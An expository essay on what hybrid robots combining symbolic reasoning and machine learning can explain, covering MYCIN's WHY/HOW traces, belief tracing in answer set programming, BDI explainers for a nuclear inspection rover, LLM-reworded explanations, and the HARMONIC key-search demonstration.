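# What robots that combine symbolic reasoning with machine learning can and cannot explain

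## Hybrid agents and what counts as explaining them

A hybrid agent is a robot or program that combines explicit symbolic reasoning with components trained on data. Suppose someone asks a robot of this kind to find a set of lost keys, and the robot first asks where the person last saw them. If the person asks why it needs to know, the robot can explain that its plan for finding lost objects requires that information and that it didn't have it. The robot then searches the room, passing the couch on the left and checking the carpet before the shelf, but it can't explain why it moved that way. In *Explaining Explaining*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues demonstrate a pair of simulated robots with roughly these abilities and limits.

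The two decisions come from different parts of the robot. The question about the keys came from its knowledge base, an explicit store of facts, concepts, rules and plans that people can read and edit. *Integrated Knowledge-based Reasoning and Data-driven Learning for Explainable Agency in Robotics* (Sridharan, 2023) gives examples of what a knowledge base can contain: the arrangement of the rooms, the axiom that picking up an object puts it in the robot's hand, the default that books are usually in the study, and the exception that cookbooks are in the kitchen. Some knowledge bases are large. The architecture behind the key-searching robots, described in *HARMONIC* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2024), has a world model with 9,000 concepts and a lexicon that covers about 25,000 senses of English words and phrases.

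A learned component, by contrast, gets its behaviour from parameters fitted to data. Examples include an object detector and a trained grasping skill. In robotics, a policy is a rule that maps what the robot senses to its next action. The policy is often a neural network, and inspecting the network shows a very long list of numbers.

Designers commonly arrange these parts in two layers. The strategic layer interprets requests, chooses goals and selects plans. The tactical layer processes sensor data and turns commands into movement. When HARMONIC's strategic layer sends the command to pick up a screwdriver, for example, the tactical layer has to identify the screwdriver, work out its position and orientation, compute a path for the gripper and send signals to the motors. The tactical layer also passes symbolic statements about the world back to the reasoner, but much information is lost in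 the process. In Sridharan's architecture, the reasoning program receives observations whose probability is high enough and stores them as true or false. A robot that was 90% certain it saw a book in the study may therefore reason as if the book were definitely there.

Knowing which layer made a decision is not enough to tell whether anybody can explain it, because the strategic layer can be opaque and the tactical layer readable. HARMONIC's tactical layer runs on behaviour trees, which are branching structures of conditions and actions that an engineer can inspect. Oruganti and colleagues grant that a large language model could do the basic work of a strategic layer, although they think it could not then explain itself well enough for people to trust it.

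### From expert systems to layered robots

Programs that answer questions about their own reasoning have existed for about fifty years. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on infectious diseases, drew conclusions from if-then rules that its builders had collected from experts. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe added a command called RULE, which printed the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP. At weekly meetings, the group noticed that an English version of the rule would help a physician understand why the program was asking its question, so they wrote a translator. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY, which users could repeat to move up the chain of goals to the top, and added HOW to move back down. Nearly all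 later commercial expert-system shells used this style of explanation.

MYCIN relied on a physician to type in its information about the patient, but a robot has to get much of its information from sensors. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes deliberative agents, which plan over a symbolic model of the world, from reactive agents, which respond to events without one. Researchers developed reactive designs out of frustration with symbolic planning, and later combined the two kinds in one machine. In *LAAIR* (2018), a fairly late example, a reactive layer controls the robot from moment to moment and can delegate to a deliberative layer, which combines skills to reach a goal. Meanwhile, engineers were increasingly building these skills with neural networks. *Integrating Intrinsic and Extrinsic Explainability* (Weber and Wermter, 2020) already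 called neural networks an irreplaceable part of robotics, and gave as one reason that robots could learn to tell objects apart by touch, which symbolic methods could not match. Vision-language-action models go further and map camera images and an instruction to robot actions within a single network. Modular robots are still in use, and *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that they outperform end-to-end designs at object navigation in real settings. It adds that intermediate signals, such as a planned path, help people understand the machine.

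### Traces, post hoc explanations and faithfulness

MYCIN could answer WHY and HOW questions because it kept a trace, a record of the facts, rules and plan steps that a reasoner used to reach a decision. Scott, Clancey and colleagues call MYCIN's trace a history tree in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. Each node holds a goal and the program's attempts to reach it by asking the user or trying rules. For each rule, the tree records whether it succeeded and, if it failed, why.

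In a sample consultation, MYCIN prompts the physician to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program prints the rule it is working on. The organism is gram-negative (a staining result), rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, so if the infection did not begin in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's certainty scale) that the organism belongs to a particular family of gut bacteria. The physician then asks how the program established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, and it cites Rule 27. When the physician asks about the staining result, the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

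A post hoc explanation, by contrast, comes from a separate method applied after the decision. Sado and colleagues note that this method need not follow the reasoning that led to the decision. One popular approach fits compact logical rules to the behaviour of a neural network. The rules may be useful for auditing, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that in many cases they explain an approximation of the network's decision boundary and may look nothing like the computation inside the network.

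An explanation can sound convincing and still be wrong about how a decision was made. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for separating two properties that researchers had often conflated: faithfulness, which is whether an explanation states what actually produced the decision, and plausibility, which is whether it convinces the person who hears it. They imagine a language system that highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would work better with these highlights than without them, because the sensible-looking ones would accompany correct answers, even though none of the highlights would reflect how the system decided.

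So neither users' satisfaction nor their success is evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out asking people to judge faithfulness directly, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For neural networks, that leaves indirect testing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because researchers can assess it only through proxies, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

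A symbolic reasoner's explanation is much easier to check, because one can delete a fact that the trace cites, run the reasoner again and see whether the plan changes. The check is still worth running. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof like any other. They point to attention weights, the numbers a language model uses to weight the words in its input, which researchers first took for a built-in explanation and later came to doubt. They would also replace the yes-or-no verdict with a judgment of how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs.

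Even a trace that passes every test eventually reaches an input it cannot explain. MYCIN's chain of HOW answers ended at "You said so", which was fairly harmless because the physician knew where the staining result came from. On a robot, the chain typically ends at an object detector, which cannot be questioned in the same way. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) notes that explanations drawn from the explicit symbolic computation are faithful to that computation, but do not by themselves explain how the neural part produced its symbols. Steps within the chain can also be partly opaque. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) gives the example of NLProlog, which reasons in readable proof steps while the similarity score used within each step stays hidden.

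Weber and Wermter discuss a humanoid robot, NICO, that grasps the wrong object because it either misunderstood the command or misidentified what was on the table. In the second case, a trace could record that the person wanted the apple, that this object was the apple, and that the robot therefore picked it up. That trace would be a faithful account of the planner, but it would not explain why the robot mistook the object for the apple, which is the only thing the person wants to know.

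The explanation gap is the part of an agent's behaviour that its explanations leave out. How much it matters depends on the question, and people ask questions without regard to module boundaries. Love and colleagues observe that people ask why the robot did not go to the kitchen rather than why pose estimation failed, because they do not know that the robot does pose estimation. Explaining each module separately does not fully solve this problem. Weber and Wermter object that the listener must still work out how the symbolic and neural parts interacted.

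### Why a behaviour goes unexplained

An explanation gap can have quite different causes, and they call for different repairs.

Sometimes the module is opaque. A robot could store every sensor reading and intermediate number from the neural policy that steers it around a couch, and the record would still contain no reason that a person could use. Weber and Wermter point out that most methods for probing such networks highlight influential parts of the input. A highlighted patch of pixels is ambiguous, and a robot that communicates by speech and gesture has no good way to convey it. They suggest that no one, except perhaps specialists, could interpret a heatmap over sound frequencies.

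Other modules are readable but give the explanation system nothing it can use. MYCIN chose drug treatments with an algorithm written in LISP. A programmer could follow the code, but MYCIN's explanation routines worked on rules, so William Clancey set out to turn the algorithm into rules the routines could use. Love and colleagues note that explanations from present-day robots may likewise be only as good as the information the robot makes available, and that more detailed logging can extend what it can explain. Gaps of this kind are the most tractable because closing them takes ordinary engineering work.

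Adding a log file is not always enough to make an agent explainable, though. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and was surprised by how little its explanation facility could help them. MYCIN tries the rules that bear on a goal in the order people entered them, and often that is the only reason it asked one question before another. The order of conditions within a rule did reflect medical strategy, such as establishing that the patient has meningitis before asking whether the infection is bacterial, but nobody had written the strategy down. The rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight also left out the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, so MYCIN could print the rule but not justify it. MYCIN had no neural network and a person could read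 every rule it had, so an explicit knowledge base does not close the explanation gap by itself.

In other cases, a true explanation exists but would not help. Nirenburg and colleagues remark that it would be "pointless" to ask a robot exactly how it extends its arm. This seems right for a person who wants her keys back, since the full answer would be a table of joint angles and motor commands. MYCIN's builders had faced a milder form of the problem. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) built a prototype that used knowledge of complexity and importance to fit its explanations to the user, so that an expert and a novice could get different amounts of detail about the same conclusion.

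However, whether detail is pointless depends on who is asking. An engineer who wants to know why the arm struck a shelf may need those joint angles. Nirenburg and colleagues recommend machine learning for the modules that users do not need explained, such as motor control. This is a reasonable way to divide the work until someone does need an explanation, because they may then find that the robot cannot give one. A listener also cannot tell whether the robot is sparing them the details or has none to give.

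For any hybrid agent, we can then ask which parts of its behaviour it can explain faithfully and whether, when asked about the rest, it can truthfully say that it has no explanation.

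## How an explicit knowledge base produces an explanation

MYCIN recorded each rule as it tried it, so it could produce an explanation by printing the record. Many robots that plan with an explicit knowledge base instead give their rules and facts all at once to a solver, which returns a finished plan. A separate program then has to work out which rules and facts the plan depended on.

### Tracing a belief back through the rules

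The knowledge base in Sridharan's architecture uses answer set programming, a language of logical rules in which a solver looks for sets of statements that satisfy every rule. Each of these sets, called an answer set, describes one way the world could be, including what the robot believes at each time step and which actions it takes. *Integrated Commonsense Reasoning and Deep Learning for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (Mota, Sridharan and Leonardis, 2021) describes how a Baxter robot that rearranges blocks, fruit and toys on a table can get explanations from an answer set, using a method called belief tracing.

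To explain a belief, the program finds every rule whose conclusion matches that belief. It keeps the rules whose conditions appear in the answer set and treats each of those conditions as a new belief to explain. It repeats this until no more rules apply, which normally leaves it with something the robot observed or did. The program can also explain why the robot did not take an action, because the knowledge base contains rules about when actions are impossible.

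Mota and Sridharan (2020), in *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics*, give an example in which the robot has to put a pitcher on a red block. A white block with a green can on top of it is in the way. The robot's plan has six steps: pick up the can, put it on the table, pick up the white block, put it on the can, pick up the pitcher, and put the pitcher on the red block. Four rules are enough to answer questions about this plan. In slightly simplified notation, with the conclusion on the left of the arrow, the condition on the right and *I* standing for the time step, they are:

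```
(1)  holds(on(A,B), I+1)    ←  occurs(putdown(A,B), I)
(2)  holds(above(A,B), I)   ←  holds(on(A,B), I)
(3)  holds(below(B,A), I)   ←  holds(above(A,B), I)
(4)  ¬occurs(pickup(A), I)  ←  holds(below(A,B), I)
```

Rule 1 means that if the robot puts A down on B, then A is on B at the next step. Rules 2 and 3 connect "on", "above" and "below". Rule 4 means that the robot cannot pick up an object that is below another one.

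Suppose the robot picks up the pitcher at step 5, and someone asks why it did not pick up the green can. The pickup that did not occur matches the conclusion of rule 4, which requires the can to have been below something. The answer set contains the statement that the can was below the white block. Rule 3 derives this from the white block being above the can, rule 2 derives that from the block being on the can, and rule 1 derives that from the robot having put it there at step 4. The search stops at this action. The robot then inserts facts from the chain into a sentence template and answers, "Because white block was on the green can." If the person asks why it believed that, it replies that it put the block there at step 4. A robot without rule 1 could not give this second answer, and in Mota and Sridharan's example the robot can give it only after learning the rule from experience.

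Questions about actions that the robot did take need a different search, because the robot usually moves a can to make a later action possible. If the person asks why it picked up the green can at step 1, the program looks for rules that would have blocked its later actions. One of these actions is picking up the white block, which rule 4 would have blocked while the block was below the can. The block was below the can at step 1 but not at step 2, so the program takes this as the reason. The robot answers that it had to pick up the white block, which was below the green can. If the person asks how it knew the block was there, it replies that it observed this at the start.

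The search for why-not answers works only if some rule excluded the action. The robot could presumably have put the white block on the table rather than on the can, and none of the four rules forbids it. The solver can find several plans for the same goal, and the procedure doesn't explain why the robot followed one rather than another. MYCIN's explanations similarly left out the reasons for the order of its questions.

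Several chains can also support the same belief. Mota and colleagues do not compare them, and their program picks one at random. Some branches in a tree they published are circular: a purple cube is below a blue one, so the blue one is above the purple one, so the purple one is below the blue one. A listener would want the robot to skip these branches.

Default rules, which hold unless there is evidence against them, create another difficulty. In an earlier paper by Mota and colleagues, the robot has a default that objects on a small base are unstable. A person tells it to put a tennis ball on a small blue cube, which it can do only by assuming an exception to the default. When the person later asks why it believes the ball is on the cube, the robot replies that it observed the ball there. This is true, but it leaves out that the robot had to assume an exception, which seems more useful to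 know if the ball is about to roll off.

Belief tracing falls between a trace and a post hoc explanation. The program builds the chain after the solver has finished, and the solver may not have used the rules in that order. However, the chain uses the same rules and answer set as the plan, so it is much more likely to be faithful than an explanation from a separate model that imitates the planner. Some systems instead produce the explanation during the search itself. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (2026), a survey of explanation methods for answer set programming, describes one such solver, s(CASP), which starts from the user's query and searches for a justification.

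### How accurate the traced answers were

Mota and Sridharan tested belief tracing on 20 arrangements of real objects. They gave the robot five goals for each arrangement and asked four questions about each plan, which made 100 plans and 400 questions, and they repeated this with simulated scenes. They then compared the facts in each answer with those in an expected answer, which they had prepared partly by hand. Precision is the share of facts in the robot's answer that belonged there, and recall is the share of the expected facts that the robot gave. They ran the test with and without some rules that the robot had learned from experience. The results for the real scenes were:

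| Question | Precision without learned rules | Precision with learned rules | Recall without learned rules | Recall with learned rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the plan | 74.94% | 100% | 63.25% | 100% |
| Why did you do X? | 72.22% | 94.0% | 65.0% | 94.0% |
| Why did you not do X? | 100% | 95.92% | 68.89% | 100% |
| Why did you believe Y? | 95.74% | 100% | 95.74% | 100% |

With the learned rules, the few remaining errors were superfluous facts. That probably accounts for the small drop in precision on the why-not questions, since a robot with more rules has more reasons to cite. An earlier test by Mota and colleagues used twice as many plans and questions. With the learned rules, its results were similar, and every score was 93% or above. Without the learned rules, the robot scored between about 88% and 98%, much better than in the later test. The earlier robot learned only one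 kind of rule, so removing what it had learned presumably made less difference.

These are good scores for retrieving facts from a knowledge base, but they don't measure whether a person would find the answers useful, because no listeners judged them. The people who built the system also supplied the expected answers, and they had a fairly clear idea of which facts it should cite.

### Plans that carry their own conditions

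The belief-desire-intention (BDI) design simplifies record-keeping. A BDI agent's beliefs are what it takes to be true about itself and its surroundings, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. In most BDI agents, programmers write the plans in advance with conditions attached, and the agent chooses among the plans as its beliefs change. If the agent logs which belief triggered which plan, a program can answer many questions by looking up the relevant entry.

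In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) apply this to a wheeled rover that inspects a nuclear waste store. The manuscript dates from October 2022, but they did not post it until June 2026. They propose a design and leave the implementation to future work, so the rover's answers below are ones they think it should be able to give.

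The rover patrols a series of waypoints among steel drums of low-level radioactive waste and takes a radiation reading at each. It has to keep a set distance from the drums and, if it can, avoid areas of high radiation. Luckcuck and colleagues send all the rover's information through a part they call the Central Executive, which contains the BDI agent and an Explainer. The Explainer stores the raw sensor data, the beliefs the agent formed from them, and which plan the agent chose and why. Other modules may exchange data directly to avoid a bottleneck, as long as the Central Executive gets a copy, because nobody may be able to explain what a part of the rover does if it works entirely separately from the rest.

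Suppose the rover is driving from Waypoint A to Waypoint B when its sensors detect something ahead. The agent forms the belief that there is an obstacle, drops its plan and drives to Waypoint C. An operator asks why it went to C instead of B. The Explainer has the sensor reading, the belief and the change of plan, so it can answer that the sensors indicate an obstacle between A and B and that the rover is not supposed to collide with obstacles. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest it could also show the operator a picture of the supposed obstacle.

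A log cannot be used to answer questions about situations that have never come up. For example, a nuclear inspector might ask, "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?", but the agent controlling the rover may never have evaluated going there. Luckcuck and colleagues propose a "dry run" for these questions. The Explainer instructs the agent to go to Waypoint X, and the agent evaluates the instruction as if it were real. The relevant plan fails because X is too close to a drum, and the Explainer reports that, according to the map, X is closer to a drum than the rover may go. The inspector could do this in a simulated environment before anyone connects the agent to a robot, and could go through the safety rules one at a time.

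This idea is appealing because the answer comes from the same reasoning that would control the rover. But existing agents would need changes so that the Explainer can find the plan that matches a question and start the agent's reasoning on demand. An implementation would also have to prevent the dry run from driving the motors, or an instruction that unexpectedly passed would send the rover towards the drum. Each dry run tests one instruction against one set of beliefs, so the rover might reject an instruction to go to X today and accept it tomorrow because its map has changed.

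For stronger assurance, Luckcuck and colleagues point to model checking, in which a program examines every possible run of the agent's code and proves that the agent's decisions always have some property. This works for agents written in GWENDOLEN, a BDI programming language, and it checks the same code the agent will run. An inspector would probably want both a proof and a dry run, because the proof covers far more cases and the dry run gives an answer that is much easier to follow.

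Other parts of the proposal have closer precedents. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) uses Jason, an existing platform for BDI agents, to model a robot as a set of beliefs, goals and plan templates. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives an algorithm for answering questions of the form "why did you do this instead of that?", such as the operator's question about Waypoint C.

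Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee. The kitchen has free but poor coffee and requires a staff card. A colleague called Ann has better coffee in her office, but she has to be there. The shop sells good coffee. The agent takes its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. If someone asks why it took its own card, the algorithm collects every goal, belief and preference that bears on the action and returns six: it wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was not in her office, it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the algorithm drops the reasons that apply to both options. The remaining reasons are that it had its own card and preferred to use it.

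These preferences allow the agent to explain choices that no rule determined, such as where to put the white block in the earlier example. But they may not explain much. If two options were available and the agent took one, the basic version of the algorithm infers that the agent preferred that one, so "I preferred my own card" could mean no more than "I took my own card". Winikoff notes that designers can get more precise reasons by adding to the plans how each option affects the things the agent values. They then have to make sure that the agent chooses on that basis.

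### Explanations worded by a language model

As knowledge bases grow, explanations made from templates can become very long. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) try to fix this by having a language model rewrite the explanations. The facts come from an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate, which a program can use to draw conclusions from stored data.

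The robot arm helps a person inspect 12 metal cases for solid-state drives. If its vision system is unsure whether a case is damaged, the arm leaves that case for the person. The researchers recorded 18 runs with one person and stored three properties of each run: the number of inspections, the total time and the cost, defined as the number of times the robot was unsure. Logical rules then label one run as cheaper or faster than another. The system also labels a run as typical if each of its three values falls in the narrowest range that contains at least 68% of the recorded values for that property.

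An existing algorithm selects the facts that distinguish two runs, at one of three levels of detail, and joins them into sentences. The result is accurate but hard to read, with sentences such as "'Plan X' has makespan 'Plan X makespan'" (the makespan is the total time). The language model receives this text with an instruction to make it shorter and easier to read while keeping the meaning. This works well in the published example, where the rewritten text describes Plan X as cheaper, faster, shorter and better than Plan Y, gives the three values for each, and adds that X is typical and Y is not.

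The ontology determines which facts go into the explanation, but the language model can leave some out or add details when it rewords them. Even in the successful example, the original gives the time as 28.20 with no unit, and the language model changes this to "28.20 time units". The addition is harmless, but "28.20 minutes" would have sounded just as natural and might have been false. When the researchers ask for a shorter version, it still describes Plan X as typical but no longer mentions that Plan Y is atypical. A listener could easily consider this difference in typicality the most important one between the two plans.

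The researchers compared all 153 pairs of runs. At the highest level of detail, rewriting cut the average length from 1,789 words to 132, reduced the listening time from about 12 minutes to less than one, and made the text much easier to read on a standard readability formula. At the lowest level, the originals averaged only 28 words, and rewriting did not make them significantly easier to read. One rewrite turned a 4,876-word text into 941 words of bullet points that scored far worse for readability than the original. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues advise anyone who uses the method to inspect the explanations and adjust the prompt.

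They also conclude that the rewriting preserves the meaning, but their evidence is weak. They measured similarity by counting the words in both texts, leaving out very common ones, and comparing the counts. The average scores were 0.71, 0.87 and 0.79 at the three levels of detail, where 1 means that the counts have the same proportions. But "Plan X is cheaper than Plan Y" and "Plan Y is cheaper than Plan X" contain the same words, so a rewrite that reversed the comparison would get a perfect score. The researchers read the explanations to check for major surprises, but they ran no study with users. A better test would extract each claim from the rewritten text and look it up in the ontology, which should be feasible because the claims originally came from there.

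These texts compare two runs accurately, but they don't explain why the runs differed. The researchers had created the differences by changing the vision system's confidence threshold and the order in which the person worked. The three stored properties include neither of these, so rewording the texts could not supply the cause.

### What a trace guarantees

If the rover's log shows that it changed course because it believed there was an obstacle, that belief did trigger the new plan, assuming the logging works. Belief tracing gives the slightly weaker assurance that the conclusion follows from the robot's rules and beliefs by the steps shown. In either case, the beliefs and rules may be false.

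*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes an agent's beliefs as a view of its environment that may be partial or inaccurate. If the rover mistook a shadow for an obstacle between Waypoints A and B, its explanation would still accurately state why it turned away, even though the corridor was clear. The suggested picture would let the operator check for the obstacle without relying on the agent's beliefs.

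The rules can also be wrong. Mota and Sridharan's robot refuses to put a block on a tennis ball and explains that the ball has an irregular surface. Its rule is that nothing will stay on an irregular surface, but Mota and Sridharan mention that the robot may later find objects for which this is untrue. Until then, it will keep giving this explanation, which accurately reports the rule it used even though the rule is mistaken.

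In their experiments, when they left out the learned rules, 55% of the robot's plans for the real scenes were incorrect, leading to undesirable outcomes and failing to reach the goal. Yet its answers to why-not questions in the same condition had a precision of 100%, meaning that every fact it cited belonged in the answer. The precision of this robot's answers was therefore a poor guide to the quality of its plans.

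An explicit rule at least gives people something to disagree with. A person who hears that the ball's surface is the problem can say that this block will balance on it, and an engineer can find the rule and change it. But better reasoning tools won't find the error if they rely on the same beliefs. Even model checking has this limit. Luckcuck and colleagues give the example that one could prove an agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal, which doesn't prove that the belief will be true.

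## What two search robots can and cannot explain

Belief tracing and BDI logs cover the decisions that pass through a reasoner. Much of what a person sees a robot do happens between those decisions, as it moves and looks around. Nirenburg and colleagues' simulated search for lost keys is a useful case because they describe the whole episode and state which parts of it they left unexplained.

The two robots, a drone and a ground vehicle, both run on HARMONIC. The reasoning system in HARMONIC's strategic layer is called OntoAgent. It stores scripts, which are general outlines of activities such as looking for a lost object, and makes a plan by filling in a script with the details of the situation.

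Nirenburg and colleagues explain the robots' behaviour through "under-the-hood panels", which are windows next to the simulation. The panels show how a robot has interpreted language and images, what is on its agenda, and its "thoughts", a running account of its reasoning in English. The group first built panels like these for a program that trained doctors on a virtual patient, to earn the trust of the medical educators who would decide whether to use the program.

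### From request to report

The keys belong to a man named Danny, who is elsewhere and types his request to the ground vehicle, which leads the team. Both robots convert the request into what Nirenburg and colleagues call a text meaning representation. It consists of unambiguous concepts from the knowledge base, so the reasoner doesn't have to handle English words with several meanings.

The ground vehicle has received a request for action and has a helper, so it puts a collaborative activity on its agenda and selects the script for finding a lost object. Before it can start, it has to know what kind of object it is looking for, what the object looks like and where someone last saw it. Danny has already mentioned keys, so the robot asks him the other two questions in turn. In a separate account of the demonstration, Oruganti and colleagues add that Danny's second answer led the robots to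 prioritize the entryway in the search.

The ground vehicle then proposes the plan to the drone, which agrees. Each robot has its own strategic layer, so the drone has done much of the same reasoning independently. Both robots leave their charging stations and start searching.

The apartment has three kinds of zones: spaces that both robots can reach, raised surfaces that only the drone can reach, and spaces under furniture that only the ground vehicle can reach. Oruganti and colleagues give the part of the plan that covers the zones. In simplified form, it reads:

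```
for each zone the robot knows it can search:
    search the zone
    stop when the object's location becomes known
    consider reporting to the team
```

The second line covers nearly everything the robots physically do. When the plan reaches this line, the strategic layer sends a command and the tactical layer takes over. According to Nirenburg and colleagues, the strategic layer has information about which zones exist but does not guide the robots through them.

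As the robots move, the tactical layer sends data about the objects it detects to the strategic layer, which converts the data into visual meaning representations. These have much the same form as those for text. At one point the panel shows what the ground vehicle sees as it looks at a spot on a striped carpet. Whenever a robot finishes a zone, it reports the result to the other robot.

When the ground vehicle detects some keys, it compares their features with Danny's description. They match, so it stops searching and tells the drone and then Danny. It words the two reports differently because the robots use compass directions, such as "north of the couch", but most people would rather hear "behind the couch".

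The table lists the layer responsible for each step and whether the panels show a reason for it.

| Step | Layer responsible | Do the panels show a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret Danny's request | Strategic | Mainly the resulting interpretation |
| Put the search on the agenda and select a plan | Strategic | Yes: Danny asked for help and the robot has a helper |
| Ask Danny for missing facts | Strategic | Yes: the plan has preconditions that the robot has not met |
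| Agree on the plan with the drone | Strategic, in both robots | Yes, in each robot's thoughts |
| Go on to another zone | Strategic, using zones that people defined | Partly: the plan calls for a search of each zone |
| Move through a zone | Tactical | No |
| Detect and label objects | Tactical | No, only the result |
| Decide that these are Danny's keys | Strategic | Yes: the features match |
| Report the find | Strategic | Yes for the decision to report, but not for the choice of words |

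Counting rows makes the robots look more explainable than they would seem to someone watching them. Most rows belong to the strategic layer, but if Danny were at home, he would mostly see the robots moving through a zone, which is covered by a single row.

The rows marked "yes" also depend on a translation, because OntoAgent reasons in its own formal language and the English thoughts are for human readers. If the translation left out a condition, the panel would be misleading even though the reasoning behind it was symbolic. One could test this by changing a fact, running the search again and checking whether the plan and the thoughts change together, but Nirenburg and colleagues do not report such a test. They suggest that panels could be an alternative to benchmarks as a standard for evaluating AI systems. Unlike a benchmark score, panels let an expert check how a system reached its result.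 But a single search in which the robot finds the keys is little evidence of how informative the panels would be when something goes wrong.

### Who needs the movement explained?

Nirenburg and colleagues write that the panels are not meant to capture "unexplainables that are implemented using machine learning", such as what drives the robots' movement and how the robots approach searching a space.

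Nirenburg and colleagues do not regard this as much of a loss. They think an agent should above all explain what its users want explained, so that users come to trust it. They would therefore leave the early stages of perception and motor control, including how a robot keeps its balance on uneven ground, to machine learning. They would use explicit knowledge to interpret what the robot perceives and decide what to do. They acknowledge that developers benefit from explanations too, but treat this as a separate concern.

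The argument is convincing for balance. A list of the drone's rotor speeds would be useless to Danny. He might ask why the drone wobbled and knocked over a lamp, and would probably be satisfied to hear that there was a draught from the window. To give that answer, the drone needs a record of what disturbed it, but not of how its controller responded.

Route is a harder case. Danny might want to know why the ground vehicle drove across a wet floor, or why the drone flew past a sleeping baby instead of going through the hall. These questions are about a choice between alternatives, and the answer could change what he tells the robot next time. The operator of the nuclear rover asked a similar question when the rover drove to a different waypoint.

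Nirenburg and colleagues could reply by pointing to GPS systems, which also choose routes and which they list among the non-critical technologies that people happily use without explanations. However, a driver can look at the suggested route and ignore it. Danny finds out which way the robot went only after it has gone there, if at all, so he has more reason to ask about it.

The argument is weakest for search order. A robot's search order often reflects an assumption about where the object is likely to be, and the object's owner may know better. If Danny hears that the robot will search the couch last because keys are usually near a door, he can reply that he was sitting on the couch all evening. He would have even more questions after an unsuccessful search, because he would have to decide whether to look again in the same places.

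Other researchers have expected people to wonder about this. *Where to look first?* (2015), a paper on household robots that fetch things, describes a hypothetical robot that is asked for a mug. It drives to the middle of the room, turns around several times and then slowly searches everything on its map. According to the paper, the user would find this hard to make sense of, because the robot searches everywhere even after getting an overview. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes ICEE, a system that explained how programs in a project named CALO carried out tasks. ICEE sorted users' questions into types to choose a suitable way to answer each one. The types included questions about the order of tasks, the motivation for a task and its status.

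This is only modest evidence. The mug example is imaginary, and ICEE's categories show what its designers prepared for, which may differ from what users asked. But Nirenburg and colleagues do not cite a survey of users either. They introduce the point about arms and balance with "we all understand", which is reasonable there, but they add the approach to searching to the unexplainables without a separate argument. If an agent should explain what its users want explained, it should probably explain its search order.

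### What controlled the search

The papers on HARMONIC describe something more ordinary than a neural network deciding how to search the apartment, which is what the phrase "implemented using machine learning" suggests.

The tactical layer runs on behaviour trees, which began as a way to control characters in video games. The program works through the branches from left to right, so those further left have priority. In HARMONIC's robots, the leftmost branches avoid collisions. The next branches look after the robot's own needs, followed by those that carry out commands from the strategic layer, and then by fallback behaviours such as wandering at random or waiting at the base station. If a chair blocks the ground vehicle during a search, the collision branch takes over, and the search continues once the way is clear. The program looks up the current commands and conditions on a "blackboard",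 a shared store that the robot keeps updating.

Each zone contains waypoints, which are positions the robots use as they search. Oruganti and colleagues report that they designated the zones and waypoints by hand. They plan to have machine learning models map zones so that robots can adapt to new environments. They ran the demonstration in a simulator built with a game engine and simplified the robots' behaviours, because complex physical actions were not the focus.

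Machine learning is therefore probably not the reason this search went unexplained. Nirenburg and colleagues may have been describing the architecture in general. Elsewhere in the same paper, they write that the tactical layer relies on data-driven tools to recognise what it perceives and to carry out actions. Machine learning could still have played some part in the demonstration, since a behaviour tree can call a learned policy. Oruganti and colleagues write that the tactical layer followed a "waypoint strategy", but they don't specify how it chose the order of waypoints within a zone or the path between them.

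The difference determines how hard the explanation gap would be to close. Suppose Danny asks why the ground vehicle passed the couch on the left. If it was following a list of waypoints, it could answer that the next waypoint was on that side and that an engineer had put it there. If it was driving to the nearest waypoint it had not visited, it could say so. Both answers require only a record of what the tactical layer did and some way of turning the record into English, not a new method of interpreting neural networks. If a neural policy chose the path, the same record would show where the robot went but not why.

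An answer based on a fixed list would explain little, as was true of MYCIN's explanation for the order of its questions. The engineer may have had a good reason for placing the waypoint there, but the robot could not give it unless somebody had written it down. Still, the answer would be faithful, and Danny would learn that a person had made the choice.

Part of the search order came from the strategic layer rather than the tactical layer. The strategic layer had the list of zones, and it moved the entryway up the order because Danny's answer pointed there. The robot therefore had the information to explain why it gave the entryway priority. It could also explain that the drone checked the top of a cupboard because the ground vehicle could not reach it. The robots may have searched the remaining zones simply in the order they were listed. Part of the robots' approach to searching can therefore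 be explained, because it came from a conversation that the panels display.

### Claims about what HARMONIC can explain

Nirenburg and colleagues also claim more broadly in *Explaining Explaining* that their agents' explanations make clear the relative contributions of symbolic and data-driven methods, much as a doctor might explain both how a procedure works and what percentage of patients it cures.

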